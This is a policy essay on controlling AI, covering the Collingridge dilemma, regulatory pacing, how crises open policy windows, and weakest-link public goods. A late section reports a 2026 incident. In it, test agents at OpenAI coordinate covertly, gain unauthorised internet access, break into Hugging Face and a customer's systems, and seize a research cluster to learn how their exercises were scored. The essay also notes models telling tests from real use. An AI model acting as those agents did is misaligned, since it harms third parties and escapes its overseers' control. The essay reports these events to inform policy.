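People can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about them while they can still change the technology. Collingridge argued that this seldom happens. When a technology is new, its makers could easily change it, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the harm is obvious, "control has become costly and slow".

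Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, repeats Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 a government could have changed the design or use of cars fairly easily, but it could not have foreseen air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. Today these effects are easy to see, but cars are harder to change because whole cities depend on them.

Collingridge called this growing dependence entrenchment. Other technologies adapt to the first one, so changing it means changing many things at once. Parson adds in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that a successful technology attracts people with a financial or political interest in keeping it. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) lists three further obstacles that Collingridge described and later writers mostly ignore. Competing firms or countries may all try to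 improve the same design and stop looking for alternatives. Experts whose work depends on the technology may dismiss criticism of it. And large projects, such as nuclear power stations, take so long to build and cost so much that their owners are reluctant to abandon them.

Attempts to control frontier AI face similar obstacles. The leading companies compete to improve broadly similar systems and employ many of the people who understand them best. They have also announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks.

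Collingridge also described how planners can make their own forecasts come true. Energy planners who expect high demand build large power stations as a precaution, and consumers then use the extra electricity, so the forecast looks correct. A company that builds data centres for an expected boom in AI likewise has a strong reason to get people to use more AI.

### Keeping decisions easy to correct

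Collingridge advised people to assume that they would make mistakes and to prefer decisions they could easily correct, since he didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover and undo a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little harm in the meantime. He therefore favoured keeping several alternatives available, choosing options with low fixed costs, and building many small units rather than a few large ones.

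This flexibility usually costs money. Suppose a hospital has to choose between two AI systems for the next five years. The first costs $10 million a year, but replacing it would cost $50 million. The second costs $12 million a year, but replacing it would cost only $5 million. If q is the probability that the hospital will have to replace its system at the end of the five years, the expected costs in millions of dollars are:

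first system: 50 + 50q

second system: 60 + 5q

The second is cheaper if q is above about 22%.

Collingridge denies that anyone can predict the effects of a new technology, so Croy objects that he gives people no way to estimate q. Croy argues that if people knew nothing, they might as well choose at random. He is right that Collingridge's advice depends on some prediction, but it may not need much. The hospital only has to judge whether q is above or below 22%. Croy himself thinks knowledge comes in degrees. In 1990, for instance, people could predict the effects of electric cars much better than anyone in 1908 could predict those of the first mass-produced cars. He suggests developing several versions of a technology and making sure some are easy to correct. He also thinks a less flexible choice can be reasonable when time is short, as in the search for a cure for AIDS.

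Genus and Stirling are more sympathetic to Collingridge. They complain that researchers often cite his dilemma but neglect the rest of his work, which was largely about who gets to control technology. He wanted people outside the usual experts and large organisations to take part in decisions, and to keep questioning a technology for as long as it was in use. But he never explained how to decide who should take part or how they could influence more powerful groups. Genus and Stirling also concede that his preference for small steps fits badly with problems such as climate change, which may require large, urgent changes.

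Collingridge's approach also depends on surviving one's mistakes. He thought people should avoid decisions they could not take in small steps. For AI, this would favour releasing a model to a few users first and keeping it on the company's own servers, where the company can still withdraw it, rather than publishing its files, which cannot be recalled. It would also count against building a system whose first serious failure might permanently end human control.

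### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the rules that govern it. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) attributes this gap to science and technology speeding up while legal and ethical oversight has slowed down. Its introduction gives the example of privacy law, where legislators write rules for current information technology, but companies soon adopt new practices that the wording doesn't cover.

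This problem differs from the Collingridge dilemma, though a single technology can raise both. A law can be out of date on the day it takes effect even if everyone understood the danger from the start and nobody opposed the law. A technology can also become entrenched while changing slowly. The lead compound in petrol changed little over several decades, so legislators had plenty of time to write a rule that would still fit it.

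Some of the delay is deliberate. *Sticky Regulations* (Nielson, 2017) describes how the American government created procedures to let the public take part in regulation and to check that its benefits outweigh its costs. These procedures delay new rules and sometimes prevent them. Removing the procedures would speed up bad rules as well as good ones. Companies also need some confidence that a rule will last before they spend years preparing to comply with it.

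### How much AI changes while legislators work

If a capability doubles every d months and a rule takes L months to make and bring into force, the capability grows during that time by a factor of:

2^(L/d)

The table gives this factor for two doubling times.

| Time to make the rule | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 8 |
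| 24 months | 11 | 64 |
| 48 months | 116 | 4,096 |

Small savings of time can therefore matter a lot. If a capability doubles every four months and legislators finish in 12 months instead of 24, it grows 8-fold in that time rather than 64-fold.

These doubling times are close to estimates for one measure of AI capability, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates it using mostly software tasks. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every 196 days, or six and a half months, since 2019. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute put the more recent doubling time at 4.2 months, using the length of task that models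 complete 80% of the time.

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations, and the act entered into force in August 2024. Enforcement of those rules began in August 2026. At METR's doubling time of 196 days, the length of tasks AI models can complete would have grown roughly 900-fold from the proposal to enforcement, and about 13-fold from entry into force to enforcement. The 900-fold figure overstates how outdated the rules were, because legislators wrote them after the proposal.

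The estimates for recent models are uncertain. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered these models' estimated time horizons by up to 20%. METR also has too few long tasks to test the best models properly and considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so it could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. The doubling time also depends on which years are included. In METR's January figures, it was 89 days for the period since 2024. At that rate, time horizons would grow almost 300-fold in two years, compared with 13-fold at the rate for the whole period since 2019.

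Task length is also a poor measure of danger, so a 64-fold increase in it doesn't mean 64 times as much danger. A model that can spend a week doing a company's accounts may be harmless, while one that correctly answers a few short questions about a virus might help somebody start an epidemic. The danger also depends on how reliable the model is. METR's table of January 2026 gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% time horizon of 320 minutes, but a month later Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks of only about half an hour. A model that succeeds half the time would be useless for running a bank's payments but might be good enough for a thief who can keep trying.

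Still, the calculation shows how the pacing problem makes the Collingridge dilemma worse. Suppose that AI systems will become dangerous when they can do tasks that take a skilled person 160 hours, or about a working month. If legislators need 24 months to make a law and the time horizon doubles every seven months, they have to start when systems can do 15-hour tasks. If it doubles every four months, they have to start at 2.5 hours. Faster improvement therefore forces legislators to decide earlier, when they know less about the danger.

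### Cars, aircraft and nuclear power

Governments have often taken decades to regulate a new technology. Karl Benz patented his car in 1886, but the United States did not pass a general federal law on car safety until 1966, 80 years later. The Wright brothers first flew in 1903, and federal rules for aircraft and pilots followed 23 years later, in 1926. Nuclear power was an exception. Scientists produced the first controlled chain reaction in 1942, and Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act only four years later.

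These gaps depend on what counts as the first rule. In 1901, New York State began requiring owners to register their cars, which would shorten the gap for cars to 15 years. A gap also matters less while hardly anyone uses the technology, as with aircraft in 1904. Nuclear power was unusual because the American government had developed the technology itself, and the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown how dangerous it was.

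By these standards, the rules for AI came fairly quickly. OpenAI released GPT-3, an early general-purpose language model, in 2020, and the EU began to enforce its rules for such models about six years later. But AI changed far more in those six years than cars or aircraft did in their first six.

A government can also manage a danger before it fully understands it. Parson argues that this happened with aviation and civilian nuclear power, although nobody could precisely calculate the chance of a rare disaster. Engineers added several layers of protection so that one failure would not cause a catastrophe. Skilled organisations ran a limited number of facilities or used standard designs, which made monitoring and learning from small failures easier. Almost everyone also agreed that strict control was necessary.

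According to the estimates Parson cites, the Chernobyl accident killed about 35 people soon afterwards and will eventually kill about 4,000 more through cancer. Air pollution from American coal power stations killed about 13,200 people in 2010 alone. He concedes that a few decades may be too short to judge how well people have managed the risk of very rare disasters, and that nuclear waste and the diversion of material for weapons remain serious problems.

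### When late control works

Societies have sometimes controlled a technology long after it became entrenched, as they did with leaded petrol. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, report that many experts at an American hearing in 1925 warned of its danger to health. Companies went on to sell it around the world, and governments began to phase it out only in the 1970s. Most of Europe finished between 1998 and 2005, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

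The history of leaded petrol doesn't quite fit Collingridge's account. Experts suspected the harm while the product was new and governments could still have stopped it easily. Their warnings failed partly because of the industry's influence. In Britain, as Sutton recounts in *Chemistry World*, the chemist Derek Bryce-Smith campaigned against lead for years while many research chemists depended on money from oil companies. An official inquiry in 1980 still reached a reassuring conclusion.

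Late control worked because people could remove the lead from gasoline and keep their cars. Refineries knew how to make unleaded fuel, and carmakers needed it because lead ruins the catalytic converters that clean exhaust gases. New pollution also stopped once companies stopped selling leaded fuel. But the delay exposed children to lead for half a century.

The ozone layer is a similar case. In 1974 scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy it. Companies had been selling these chemicals for decades, but governments agreed to restrict them in 1987, and substitutes later replaced most of them.

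Parson finds the same pattern for many ordinary pollutants. Control begins late but catches up, because the harm becomes harder to deny and engineers find cheaper ways to reduce it. He adds that this counts as success only if the environment doesn't collapse suddenly or suffer irreversible damage in the meantime. AI-enabled fraud and many AI-enabled cyberattacks meet this condition, but a permanent loss of control over AI would not.

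Parson also says a technology's risks are harder to manage if the harm depends mainly on how people use it, or if the technology is hard to define. He includes AI among the poorly defined technologies. A law that restricts "AI" might cover harmless spam filters but miss a dangerous program that its makers call something else.

Recombinant DNA research offers a more hopeful comparison. In the early 1970s, some biologists feared that experiments combining genetic material from different organisms might create something catastrophic. Researchers paused the experiments while experts assessed the danger, then resumed them under stricter laboratory rules. Parson thinks control was easier because the scientists formed a small, well-connected community and depended heavily on public funding. Only a few companies develop frontier AI, but they rely mostly on private money and compete for customers,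 so governments have less influence over them.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem for policymakers, which they call the evidence dilemma. AI systems are improving rapidly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

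Collingridge worried mainly about entrenched technologies, but rules can become entrenched too. Companies that have paid to comply with a rule may defend it because it keeps out new competitors. Waiting also doesn't guarantee better evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a test may miss a dangerous ability.

Early in 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued that governments should begin with limited, simple rules that impose as small a burden as possible while people learn whether stronger ones are necessary. He thought regulation often backfires and can burden people who doubt the danger and may turn out to be right. He also feared that extreme measures without strong evidence would provoke a backlash. He thought much stronger action might eventually be necessary, but he first wanted more evidence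 of imminent, concrete danger and enough detail about it to write rules that would work.

Limited rules can help produce this evidence, for example by requiring companies to disclose their test results. But Amodei also thought that AI systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields might be only one or two years away. If he is right and a stronger law takes two years to make, legislators who wait for evidence of imminent danger will finish too late. His approach can work only if governments prepare stronger rules in advance or can adopt them within months.

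### Rules that can adapt

A legislature could pass a strict rule now that takes effect only if a test reveals a particular capability. For example, if a model can break into a realistic copy of a hospital network, the rule might allow its developer to give it only to approved security teams. A capability that doubles every four months would grow 64-fold during two years of legislation, but only about 19% if officials could confirm the test result and apply the existing rule within a month. Some AI companies have already made voluntary "if-then" commitments of this kind.

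Such a rule works only as well as its test. A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, and a developer may delay testing to avoid the result. The test may also become too easy. METR's present tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so officials could not rely on them to apply a rule that took effect at 40 hours.

One solution is to apply the rule whenever tests can't rule out the dangerous capability. Several companies did something similar in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. They released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. This approach will cause more false alarms, but it gives developers a reason to improve their tests.

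Expiry dates address the opposite danger, that a bad or outdated rule will last too long. The Regulatory Review's *Reinvigorating Congressional Reauthorization* describes a proposal by the legal scholars Jonathan Adler and Christopher Walker to make important American laws temporary, so that Congress would have to reconsider them regularly instead of leaving agencies to apply old laws to new problems. But a deadlocked Congress might let a useful law expire without replacing it. A safer approach for AI would be to let detailed requirements expire while the agency keeps its basic power to respond to dangers.

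Legislators can also set the aims of a law and let an agency write and revise the details. Parson recommends giving more authority to technically competent bodies, including some power to decide which technologies a rule covers. He wants them to be able to tighten or loosen controls as they learn more. He acknowledges that this would move some power from elected politicians to experts and make it harder to hold anyone accountable for a decision.

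Delegation doesn't guarantee speed either, because the procedures Nielson describes apply to agencies, and even an agency with broad powers may take years to change a rule. Agencies may also fail to use what they learn. Blais and Wagner (2008), in *Emerging Science, Adaptive Regulation, and the Problem of Rulemaking Ruts*, observe that three decades of growing scientific information had only a limited effect on American environmental policy. A legislature could require an agency to review its AI rules every six months and explain publicly why it has kept or changed them. Such frequent reviews would require more staff and make it harder for companies to plan.

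A permanent technical body, such as the UK AI Security Institute, can reduce the delay before a decision because its staff already know how to test new models. Officials who had to hire experts after each alarming discovery would lose months. But a permanent body can become attached to its own mistakes. Genus and Stirling give the example of Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the environment in the 1930s, whose findings led to an incorrect limit for safe exposure. Collingridge thought experts should be expected to disagree. Governments should therefore also pay independent researchers to challenge their own AI institute's conclusions, and give them enough access to the models to do so.

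## What crises do to policy, and when the reaction is misdirected

Legislatures can fail to act on a known danger for years and then pass a law within months of a disaster. Researchers still use the explanation that the political scientist John Kingdon offered in 1984, that the disaster is only one of several conditions that must coincide for the law to pass.

### How a policy window opens and shuts

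Kingdon described three streams of activity that run largely independently. In the problem stream, people come to see a situation as something the government should deal with. In the policy stream, experts and officials work out proposals. In the politics stream, elections, interest groups and the public mood change what politicians are willing to do. A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, explains that a crisis can open a window, and so can a "policy entrepreneur" who promotes a proposal and looks for a chance to attach it to a problem.

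The window for changing policy closes when the press and public turn to something else, or when people realise what the solutions would cost. It can also close after politicians have promised to act, because a bill still needs votes and can be vetoed.

A focusing event is a crisis that can push an issue onto the agenda. Kingdon used the term loosely, and Thomas Birkland later made it precise enough to study. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes his definition, in which the event is sudden and relatively rare. It harms a particular place or group, or reveals a possible future harm to one, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at almost the same time. Birkland calls such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can know beforehand how much attention one will get.

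*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most of these events changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field. But attention need not lead to learning, in which policymakers work out why something failed and change policy accordingly. DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, warn that even a new law is not evidence of learning, since many laws only give more money to existing programmes. School shootings in the United States get much attention but seldom change policy, because each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. Research on floods and other disasters also suggests that a single event rarely creates an opportunity for policy change, and that experience usually has to build up over several events.

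### The sulfanilamide deaths and the drug law of 1938

By the early 1930s, most people concerned with American drug regulation agreed that the 1906 law was out of date. It did not require companies to test medicines for safety before selling them. Reformers introduced a replacement bill in 1933, but industry opposed it and it stalled in Congress for five years. Officials even put together an exhibition, which a reporter named "The American Chamber of Horrors", of harmful products that were legal under the old law.

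In the autumn of 1937, a Tennessee company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug against infections. The company had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous relative of antifreeze, without testing the mixture. It killed 105 people, many of them children, according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995), and 107 according to USP's *1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (FDCA)*. Officials could seize the product only because the company called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol, and it would have been legal to sell it as a "solution".

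President Roosevelt signed the new law on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the deaths. Ballentine (1981) writes in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* that the two sides had settled most of their arguments by 1937 but that Congress had stalled. The deaths therefore hastened a bill that was nearly finished. The outcry also reshaped the bill's provisions on drugs, according to a history by the FDA, the American drug regulator, and companies now had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Congress had learned from the deaths, because this requirement addressed their cause.

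### The Exxon Valdez and the Oil Pollution Act

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez struck a reef off Alaska and spilled about 40 million litres of crude oil. Congress had been arguing over a general law on oil spills since the 1970s, mainly about whether federal limits on shipowners' liability should override stricter state laws. It had created a cleanup fund in 1986 but had not authorised anyone to spend from it.

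The spill eventually broke this deadlock. Three more spills occurred in American waters within about a day in June 1989, which fits the finding that windows tend to open after several events. President Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990, 17 months after the Alaskan spill. The act let the states keep their stricter laws, made the fund usable and required new tankers to have double hulls, so that a hole in the outer hull would not necessarily release the cargo. DeLeo and colleagues think the act substantially changed how the country prevented and responded to spills.

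Both laws depended on work done before the disasters. The drug bill was almost five years old, and the oil law drew on about fifteen years of drafts and disputes. If Congress had started from nothing, public attention might have faded before Congress had a bill to vote on. This is a reason to draft and debate AI rules even while they have no chance of passing.

Two successes don't show how often crises produce good laws. According to *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), scholars commonly say that new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals. But looking for the disaster behind each famous law misses the disasters that led to no law. The same selection bias affects studies of recorded storms.

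### Why governments pay for relief rather than prevention

Politicians may have more reason to prevent disasters if voters reward them for it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether voters do, using county results from the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself over time and accounted for nationwide changes between elections.

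Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief. If relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 spent. Only direct payments to individuals had this effect. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences, had no detectable effect on votes. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

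Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within a single four-year election cycle and about $15 in all, after allowing for interest and for defences wearing out. These figures are uncertain, and the margin of error around the $7 runs from about $1.60 to $13. The estimate is also an average for past projects, so the next dollar would prevent less if officials had already chosen the best ones.

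The finding doesn't necessarily mean that voters are short-sighted. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed Americans and found that large majorities wanted more spending on prevention, even if it meant higher taxes or less relief. Their respondents were not a random sample, but voting results also suggest support for prevention, since local ballot measures on it passed as often as other measures. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters can't reward prevention because they seldom hear about it. They cite a study in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention.

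The two studies are compatible, because voters may want prevention without knowing which politician provided it. In that case, a politician who wants to be re-elected has little reason to provide it. The problem could be worse with AI. People can see a flood wall, but few would hear of a cyberattack that failed because a ministry had replaced its old software.

### Too much reaction and the wrong target

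A reaction to a crisis can go wrong by being excessive or misdirected. An excessive reaction reduces the danger but does more harm than it prevents, while a misdirected one does little to reduce the danger. After the sulfanilamide deaths, a ban on all sulfa drugs would have been excessive, because it would have prevented some poisonings but left many people to die of infections. A law that only policed the use of the word "elixir" would have been misdirected, because another company could have sold the same poison under a different name.

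Individuals can overreact to crises, just as governments can. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, although driving is far more dangerous per kilometre. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006) that this caused about 1,500 additional road deaths over the following year, about six times the 246 deaths among passengers and crew on the four hijacked planes. Other researchers attribute part of the increase to stress, which may have made people drive worse, so the number who died because they avoided flying is uncertain. The attacks also prompted a useful response, with governments around the world tightening aviation security.

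After the nuclear accident at Fukushima in March 2011, Japan shut down all its reactors over the next few years and burned more imported fuel instead. Electricity prices rose, so people used less heating. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, estimated that this caused about 1,280 extra deaths in cold weather between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of the population. If the rest of the country responded in the same way, the total would be about 4,600. Projections put eventual deaths from the radiation at around 130, but the evacuation probably killed more than a thousand people. Whether the shutdown was deadlier than the accident therefore depends on what happened outside those cities.

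Germany had no accident, but its government closed almost half its reactors within months and decided to close the rest by 2022. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) estimated what the country's power stations would have produced without the closures. It found that coal replaced much of the lost nuclear power, and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

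Both shutdowns reduced a real danger, because a closed reactor is much less likely to melt down, but they exposed people to a larger, less dramatic one. Officials could have learned this by asking what would replace the reactors. They could also have chosen a narrower response, such as raising sea walls and moving backup generators to higher ground, which would have addressed what failed at Fukushima.

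### Would a warning event change AI policy?

Many people who worry about AI hope that a limited disaster will create the political will to prevent a greater one. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued against this in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022). His example was gain-of-function research, in which scientists give viruses new abilities, such as spreading more easily. Whatever its origin, COVID-19 showed how much damage an escaped virus could do, killing millions of people and costing trillions of dollars, but governments still did not ban the research.

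Soares thought research that makes viruses more dangerous should have been an easier case for governments than AI. Much of it relied on public money, it earned little profit, and anyone could understand the danger, whereas AI is highly profitable and its dangers are harder to explain. If governments could not agree to stop that research after a pandemic, he saw little reason to expect better after an AI accident.

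The opposing view is that the drug and oil laws are better precedents, because in both cases the cause was undisputed and a proposal was ready. Scientists still disagree about whether a laboratory was involved in COVID-19 at all, so nobody could present a ban as the obvious remedy. DeLeo and colleagues also argue that the pandemic was not a classic focusing event, because it unfolded slowly, affected the whole world and did not surprise experts. It may therefore be a poor guide to how a sudden AI accident would affect policy. The lack of action was also not permanent, since President Trump suspended federal funding for some dangerous research of this kind in May 2025, five years after the pandemic began.

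That delay partly supports Soares. If AI capabilities double every few months, a response that takes five years may come too late. For his opponents to be right, warning events must lead to useful measures quickly, not just have some effect eventually.

### The break-in of July 2026

A real case occurred in 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of their isolated environments during tests at OpenAI and into other companies' computers. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release.

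The first signs appeared two months earlier. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent in a training run left a note for other agents on 12 May, although they were supposed to work separately. On 26 May an agent gained internet access without permission. An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour late that month, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not know about the agents' message board or grasp its significance. They repaired the affected system and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the company's technical report that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs.

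By 8 July the agents had set up a new message board. They were working on a set of hacking exercises, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved, and many of the agents were looking for ways to cheat. One agent broke into an application that a customer was running on the cloud platform Modal. From 11 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, where they ran commands on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Other agents later gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, 54 days after the first unauthorised access to the internet.

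Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators, from METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the exercises were scored. The agents had already worked out the answers but expected the scoring system to check how they had got them. It did not, so the attack gained them nothing. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their written reasoning that it went beyond their task.

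The investigators had six days at OpenAI, focused on one week of events, and did not check the company's own report. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, though the investigators say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. Their account is therefore strong evidence about what the agents did that week, but weaker evidence about why OpenAI took so long to notice.

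### Attention and ready proposals

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It meets most of Birkland's definition, since it was sudden, unusual and revealed a possible future harm. But the known damage was small, with no deaths and no loss of OpenAI's customer data, and the public learned of it in stages over about six weeks. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July, and the detailed reports came out on 26 August. Anyone can photograph the beach after an oil spill, but policymakers and journalists depended on OpenAI, the company responsible, for most of what they knew about this incident.

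The incident drew press coverage and some official measures, and OpenAI delayed training runs and tightened its safeguards. Whether such attention influences legislators may depend on the topic. Signé cites Schiff (2024), who found that public discussion of AI on social media influenced the US Congress's agenda when it concerned the economy but not when it concerned ethics. Agents ignoring their instructions isn't clearly an economic or an ethical issue, so we can't tell from the study how Congress would respond to it.

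Some relevant proposals were ready before the event. California already required large developers to report the most serious safety incidents, and other legislatures could copy its law. Rules for testing models before release were also well developed, but a rule that applies only at release would not have covered a model that OpenAI never meant to release. After the event, METR called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder, including whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower ones first so that the public gets the basic facts sooner.

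A halt on new data centres had also been proposed before the break-in, for different reasons. Some American towns and counties had already stopped approving them, mostly over electricity, water and noise, and Senator Bernie Sanders had called for a national halt in December 2025. The table compares what a halt and other measures would have changed in July.

| Measure | Likely effect on the July break-in |
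|---|---|
| Stricter isolation and monitoring of models under test | Might have prevented it or revealed it weeks earlier |
| A duty to report early signs as well as serious incidents | Might have brought the events of May to the attention of people able to act |
| Safety tests required only before public release | None, because the main model was for internal use |
| A halt on approvals of new data centres | None, because the agents ran on machines that already existed |

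A halt on data centres would be a misdirected response to the danger that the break-in revealed, though it might be justified on other grounds. If it made computing power scarcer, it could slow the training of later models and give people more time to improve safeguards, but a local halt would do little to stop companies from building elsewhere. Residents may also have good reasons to object to a data centre next door. Signé recounts an older theory in which people look for problems that their existing solutions might answer, and this proposal could easily be used in that way. The risk is that politicians approve a halt, the public believes the problem of escaping agents has been dealt with, and the opportunity for reform passes before anyone has improved how companies isolate and monitor their models.

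### Why one episode cannot settle the theory

The aftermath of July 2026 can provide only limited evidence about Soares's argument. Suppose an incident like this has a 10% chance of leading to a useful law within a year if he is right, and a 40% chance if his opponents are right. Someone who starts out undecided and sees no such law should become only 60% confident that Soares is right. If a law does pass, that confidence should fall to 20%. This is a larger change, but someone would then have to show that the incident caused the law. The bill might have been about to pass anyway, or an election or another accident might have mattered more.

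Either side could also explain away a disappointing result. Soares's opponents can say the damage was too small to count if nothing changes, and Soares can say a new law is too weak to matter if one passes. Kingdon's theory has a similar weakness, since anyone can decide after the event whether a policy window was open. Signé describes attempts to fix this with measurable signs of an open window, such as a sudden change in social indicators, a technically feasible proposal and limited organised opposition. People who disagree about warning events could write down beforehand how much damage would count and what a useful law would contain.

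On the same assumptions, five incidents without a useful law would raise an undecided person's confidence in Soares to about 88%, if each were an independent test. They would not be entirely independent, because legislators who ignored four incidents might have grown used to them, or might act on the fifth, as the research on repeated disasters suggests.

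## Whether everyone must act well or only a few

A well-aimed law or promise still has to change the conduct of the people who could cause the harm. Some dangers require all of them to act well, while for others one capable country or company acting well is enough.

### Three ways in which efforts combine

Economists ask this question about public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped to provide them. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described three rules by which the contributions of n people, x₁ to xₙ, produce the total X that their community receives:

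sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

best shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* gives economist Scott Barrett's example of each. Climate change follows the sum, because warming depends on the world's total emissions, and each country is tempted to leave the cuts to others. Eradicating a disease follows the weakest-link rule, because one country that fails can keep the disease alive for everyone. Somalia had the world's last naturally occurring case of smallpox in 1977, and the disease would have survived if people there had failed to isolate the patient and vaccinate his contacts. Somalia's government fell in 1991, and Barrett doubts that the world could eradicate smallpox under such conditions. Deflecting an asteroid takes one best shot, and a single country would have reason enough to pay for it alone because the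 alternative is extinction.

Suppose five AI developers decide independently, and each has a 90% chance of acting safely. If all five must act safely, the chance of success is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If one is enough, it is 1 − 0.1⁵, or 99.999%. The table shows what happens when one of the five becomes less careful.

| Rule | All five at 90% | Four at 90%, one at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest link: chance that all five act safely | 59% | 33% |
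| Best shot: chance that at least one acts safely | 99.999% | 99.995% |
| Sum: average number who act safely | 4.5 | 4.1 |

Under the weakest-link rule, each developer would need a 98% chance of acting safely for the group to have a 90% chance of success. Adding developers lowers the group's chance, which is only 35% when ten developers each have a 90% chance of acting safely.

These results assume that the developers' mistakes are independent. If all five relied on the same safety test, a flaw in it would make them fail together. In the extreme case, where they always succeed or fail together, the chance of success is 90% under both the weakest-link and the best-shot rule. Shared methods therefore raise the chance of success when everyone must succeed, but lower it when one success is enough.

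The rule also affects how hard people try. Hirshleifer showed that people undersupply a public good least when it depends on the weakest link, more when it depends on the sum of their efforts, and most when it depends on the best shot. Someone who holds one section of a dyke knows that the village will flood if he leaves, but someone who hopes for a cure can wait for another laboratory to find it. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this with volunteers and strongly confirmed it. Hirshleifer thought the effect helped explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters.

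This is mildly encouraging for dangers that depend on the weakest AI developer. But developers, unlike the villagers on the dyke, are tempted to skip a test because doing so may win them their rivals' customers.

### Which rule fits AI

Misuse of published models comes closest to the weakest-link rule. If one developer publishes the files of a model that can help people make a biological weapon, the other developers cannot recall them, however careful they are. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* describes the same problem among companies that make DNA to order, where a single unregulated supplier can serve customers the rest would turn away. But the rule applies only to developers able to build such a model. They are few when a capability first appears, and their number grows as the capability becomes cheaper to reproduce.

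For many everyday harms, society's protection is the sum of what each organisation does. Each operator who installed the PHP fix in October 2026 protected one more service, even though millions of others remained exposed. An AI system that gives bad medical advice harms the patients of the hospitals that use it. The sum is no longer a good description when many organisations depend on one supplier, because a single failure can then affect all of them.

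Finding a remedy is a best-shot problem, but many people usually have to use it. One group of programmers could write the PHP fix, but millions of operators had to install it. Similarly, one laboratory might discover how to give AI systems reliably safe goals, but if a single misaligned system could cause a catastrophe, every developer able to build one would have to use the method. The discovery isn't certain either. A review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* points out that governments tend to undersupply even goods that one country could provide, because each would rather have another pay.

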